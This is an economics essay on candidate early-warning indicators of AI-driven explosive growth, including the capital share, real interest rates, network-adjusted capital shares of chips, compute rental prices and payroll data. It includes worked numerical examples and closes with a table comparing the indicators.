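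The rise in capital's share may reflect higher pure profits rather than more or better capital. Official statistics usually count whatever is left after paying workers as capital income. Suppose a firm has $100 of value added, pays $60 in wages, and owns machines that must earn $25 to satisfy its investors. The statistics show a capital share of 40 per cent, but $15 of that $40 is pure profit, perhaps because of weak competition. Barkai (2020), in *Declining Labor and Capital Shares*, measured capital costs directly and found that a large rise in pure profits, not higher capital costs, had offset the fall in labour's share. DeLong (2016), in *Should-Read*, reproduces a summary of work by Matthew Rognlie, who found much the same outside housing and thought market power was the more likely explanation.

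Even the fall in labour's share is disputed. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the transcript of an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, mentions a paper by Atkinson in which labour's share has never fallen if the accounting rules stay the same. The transcript also describes a labour share above 60 per cent as remarkable after two centuries of automation.

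We can therefore learn almost nothing about AI from the level of the capital share. A rise well above its earlier trend would be more informative, particularly if the rise remained after economists removed housing and pure profits, and if it was largest in industries that use AI heavily. It would still come late, because machines have to replace a lot of paid work before the national share moves.

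### Interest rates as a forecast

Interest rates could give an earlier warning because they depend on what people expect. Somebody who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. Economists summarise this as

r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate (after inflation), ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of their consumption, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. If θ is 1, each percentage point of expected growth adds a point to the interest rate. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue on these grounds that low long-term rates are a forecast by financial markets that transformative AI is not close, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites their 2025 paper as its reason for tracking the rate. Fear of a catastrophe would also raise rates, since there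 is no point in saving for a future one doesn't expect to see, so a high rate alone wouldn't distinguish a boom from a disaster.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy in which people expect AI labour to go to households in proportion to their wealth. This expectation affects saving and interest rates before the AI arrives. After it arrives and growth reaches 30 per cent, interest rates in the model settle at about 35 per cent.

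A bond market that was merely unsure would move much less. Suppose the real rate is normally 2 per cent, and investors give a probability p that explosive growth will begin in five years and take the rate to 35 per cent. A bond that repays one dollar in ten years is worth the average of its value in the two cases, so its yearly yield is

y = −(1/10) ln[(1 − p) e^(−0.2) + p e^(−1.85)]

| Probability of explosive growth in five years | Ten-year real interest rate |
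|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 7.2% |
| 100% | 18.5% |

A 5 per cent chance of explosive growth adds only 0.4 percentage points to interest rates, and government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily add as much. Low rates are good evidence that investors don't consider explosive growth likely within the life of the bond, but investors may still give it a small chance.

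*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used real interest rates in this way. In May 2023 the real rate was 1.2 per cent over one year and 1.6 per cent over 30 years, and the paper called the one-year rate "utterly at odds" with human-level AI arriving within 20 years. The 30-year rate supports that claim better, because a one-year rate mostly reflects expectations for the coming year. The paper also looked for unusual gaps between the prices of assets that AI would help and those it would harm, and found prices normal. Asset prices would be harder to call normal in 2026, after investors more than doubled their valuation of Anthropic in three months.

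Researchers can also test whether news about AI moves interest rates. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares yields on US government bonds before and after major model releases in 2023 and 2024. It repeats the comparison with some releases left out, because one unusual month could produce the whole result. This design removes slow influences such as government debt, but it only picks up surprises. If investors already expected a model to be good, its release wouldn't move rates, even if the model was important.

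By 1 July, the Lab's reading on real interest rates had gone from neutral to mild evidence. This was a stricter test than the one the capital share passed, because real rates fell for two decades before 2019, and under the scoring rule an indicator that was falling has to climb back above its 2010 level before it counts as evidence. However, AI developers and cloud companies are raising huge sums to build data centres, and heavy borrowing raises interest rates whether or not the investment pays off.

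### Following a dollar down the supply chain

The network-adjusted capital share is measured for one product rather than the whole economy. It is the share of spending on the product that ends up with owners of capital, counting all the firms in the supply chain. In Trammell's example, some of the price of a cup of coffee goes to the café's staff and some to its owners. The rest pays for beans, cups and electricity, and the suppliers of those also pay workers, owners and their own suppliers.

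Take a supply chain with two stages, in which a data-centre operator buys chips from a chipmaker that makes everything else it needs itself.

| | Data-centre operator | Chipmaker |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100 | $40 |
| Wages | $10 | $24 |
| Income of owners | $50 | $16 |
| Chips bought | $40 | – |

The operator looks highly automated, because its owners receive $50 of the $60 that stays in the firm, or 83 per cent. But $24 of the $40 it spends on chips goes to the chipmaker's workers. Owners at both firms receive $66 of the original $100, so the network-adjusted share is 66 per cent. If the operator replaced its last employee, the share would rise to only 76 per cent. In general,

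n_i = k_i + Σ_j a_ij n_j

where n_i is the network-adjusted share of industry i, k_i is the part of its sales that goes to its own owners, and a_ij is the part that it spends on inputs from industry j. Statistical agencies publish tables of what each industry buys from the others, so economists can solve these equations for all industries together.

A share of 100 per cent would mean that the product could be made without human work at any stage. The share for computer chips might give an early warning, according to Epoch AI's interview with Trammell. If firms automated all of chip production, the extra chips could help to automate everything else, so the share for chips should rise before the national capital share does. *AI industrial takeoff* uses the same kind of tables to calculate how fast an economy's physical capital could reproduce itself once nobody had to work.

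So far these shares show no trend towards full automation. Trammell found them flat in every industry, with chips at about 50 per cent, and in the Stanford tracker the share for electronics is flat or falling slightly. But American statisticians publish figures for chips alone only every five years, which is a serious weakness in an early-warning indicator. The figures also cover only the United States. Trammell points out that other countries, such as Japan, have automated some industries further, and that an economist in eighteenth-century France would have learned more about the Industrial Revolution to come by studying Britain than by studying France.

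Prices can cause a false alarm here too. If the chipmaker doubles its prices during a shortage but pays its workers the same, and the operator passes the increase on, the network-adjusted share rises from 66 to 76 per cent. It would rise by almost the same amount if the operator automated its last employee's job. The memory shortage of 2026 could therefore make electronics look more automated when that year's figures appear.

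### Indicators closer to firms

Changes in the return to compute should appear in company accounts and chip markets before national statistics. Three possible indicators follow from the analysis of firms above.

Marginal revenue per dollar of compute is the most direct indicator, and listed companies publish enough to estimate it every quarter. At Anthropic it varied between 0.7 and 6.3 within a year, mostly for reasons other than the productivity of chips, so a single quarter's figure is very weak evidence. It would be more informative if the ratio held steady while the industry's compute grew tenfold and customers no longer had to wait for capacity.

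Compute rental prices avoid the problem of business stealing, because they reflect demand from all firms together. Firms keep renting chips until the last one only just pays for itself, so the price indicates what that last chip is worth. If the industry's compute and its price both change, the elasticity of total spending on compute is

e = 1 + (ln change in price) / (ln change in quantity)

with both changes written as ratios. If the number of operations available doubles and the price of an operation falls by 30 per cent, e is 0.49. If the price doesn't fall, e is 1. Better models can raise this figure by increasing demand, as they do in company accounts. The quantity is essential, because a rising price with little new supply only shows that chips are scarce. Chip rents rose steeply in 2026 during just such a shortage, and mining of the cryptocurrency Pearl raised the rent of cheap chips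 for a reason that had nothing to do with AI.

Labour's share of costs in compute-rich firms should fall as AI takes over their work, but it can also fall because compute gets more expensive. If a firm spends $10 on wages and $40 on compute, labour's share is 20 per cent. It drops to 14 per cent if the price of compute rises by half and nobody loses a job. Anthropic's compute expense grew much faster than its staff in the year to September 2026. Unless pay per employee rose by nearly 80 per cent, its wages fell relative to its compute expense. It was also hiring rapidly, which suggests that people and compute still complemented each other there. The number of employees needed for a fixed amount of work would be a better measure, but no company publishes it.

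Payroll data give a broader view of whether AI is replacing people. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's research note tracks 25,000 American firms using data from the payroll company ADP. Since ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8 per cent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2.0 per cent a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1 per cent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0 per cent in the least exposed. Researchers disagree about the cause. The note cites a Danish study that found a similar age pattern but no link to whether a firm encouraged the use of AI, and another study that attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work. Replacing junior staff would raise growth only if the same firms produced more.

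Developers' own measures of automated research could give the longest warning, because research has to speed up before better AI can transform the rest of the economy. The clearest benchmark is Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining loop, but their estimate relies on engineers' impressions of their own speed. Developers also decide what to publish. A developer could produce much better evidence by withdrawing its AI tools from randomly chosen research teams for a few weeks and comparing their progress with other teams' progress.

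The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the arrival of advanced AI, uses AI developers' revenue as a marker. Total revenue is easy to follow and shows when AI is becoming large enough to matter to the economy. But it can also grow because developers take sales from other firms, raise prices or buy more inputs from suppliers, none of which makes the economy grow faster.

### How the indicators compare

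The lead times and chances of a false alarm below are rough judgements, because no economy has yet gone through explosive growth driven by AI.

| Indicator | Proposed by | Lead time | Chance of false alarm | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Nordhaus | None | Low if it lasts for years | Quarterly or yearly, often revised |
| Capital share | Nordhaus | None or little | High, since it was already rising | Quarterly |
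| Share of information capital | Nordhaus | A few years | High in any technology boom | Yearly |
| Elasticity of substitution | Nordhaus | Possibly long | High, because estimates conflict | Occasional studies |
| Electricity generation | Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Short | High in a data-centre boom | Monthly |
| Real interest rates | Chow, Halperin and Mazlish | Years, if investors see it coming | High for small rises, low for very large ones | Daily |
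| Network-adjusted capital share of chips | Trammell | Possibly years, less the delay in the data | Moderate, mainly from chip prices | Every five years |
| Marginal revenue per compute dollar | Follows from the analysis above | Possibly years | Very high | Quarterly, for a few firms |
| Compute rental prices, with quantities | Follows from the analysis above | Possibly years | High in a shortage | Prices daily, quantities only as estimates |
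| Labour's share of costs in compute-rich firms | Follows from the analysis above | A few years | High when compute prices rise | Partial, from company filings |
| Automated research | AI developers; Cunningham and colleagues | Longest | High while developers rate themselves | Irregular |
| AI developers' revenue | AI Futures Project | Possibly years | High | Quarterly or from press reports |

Chip rents, electricity generation, interest rates and the share of computing equipment would all rise in a data-centre boom, even one that never led to explosive growth. Four positive readings could therefore all result from the same construction boom. Distinguishing such a boom from the start of explosive growth would require an indicator that construction alone can't push up for long. The best candidate is productivity growth in the industries that use AI. The network-adjusted capital share of chips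 would be another if statisticians measured it every year at constant chip prices.
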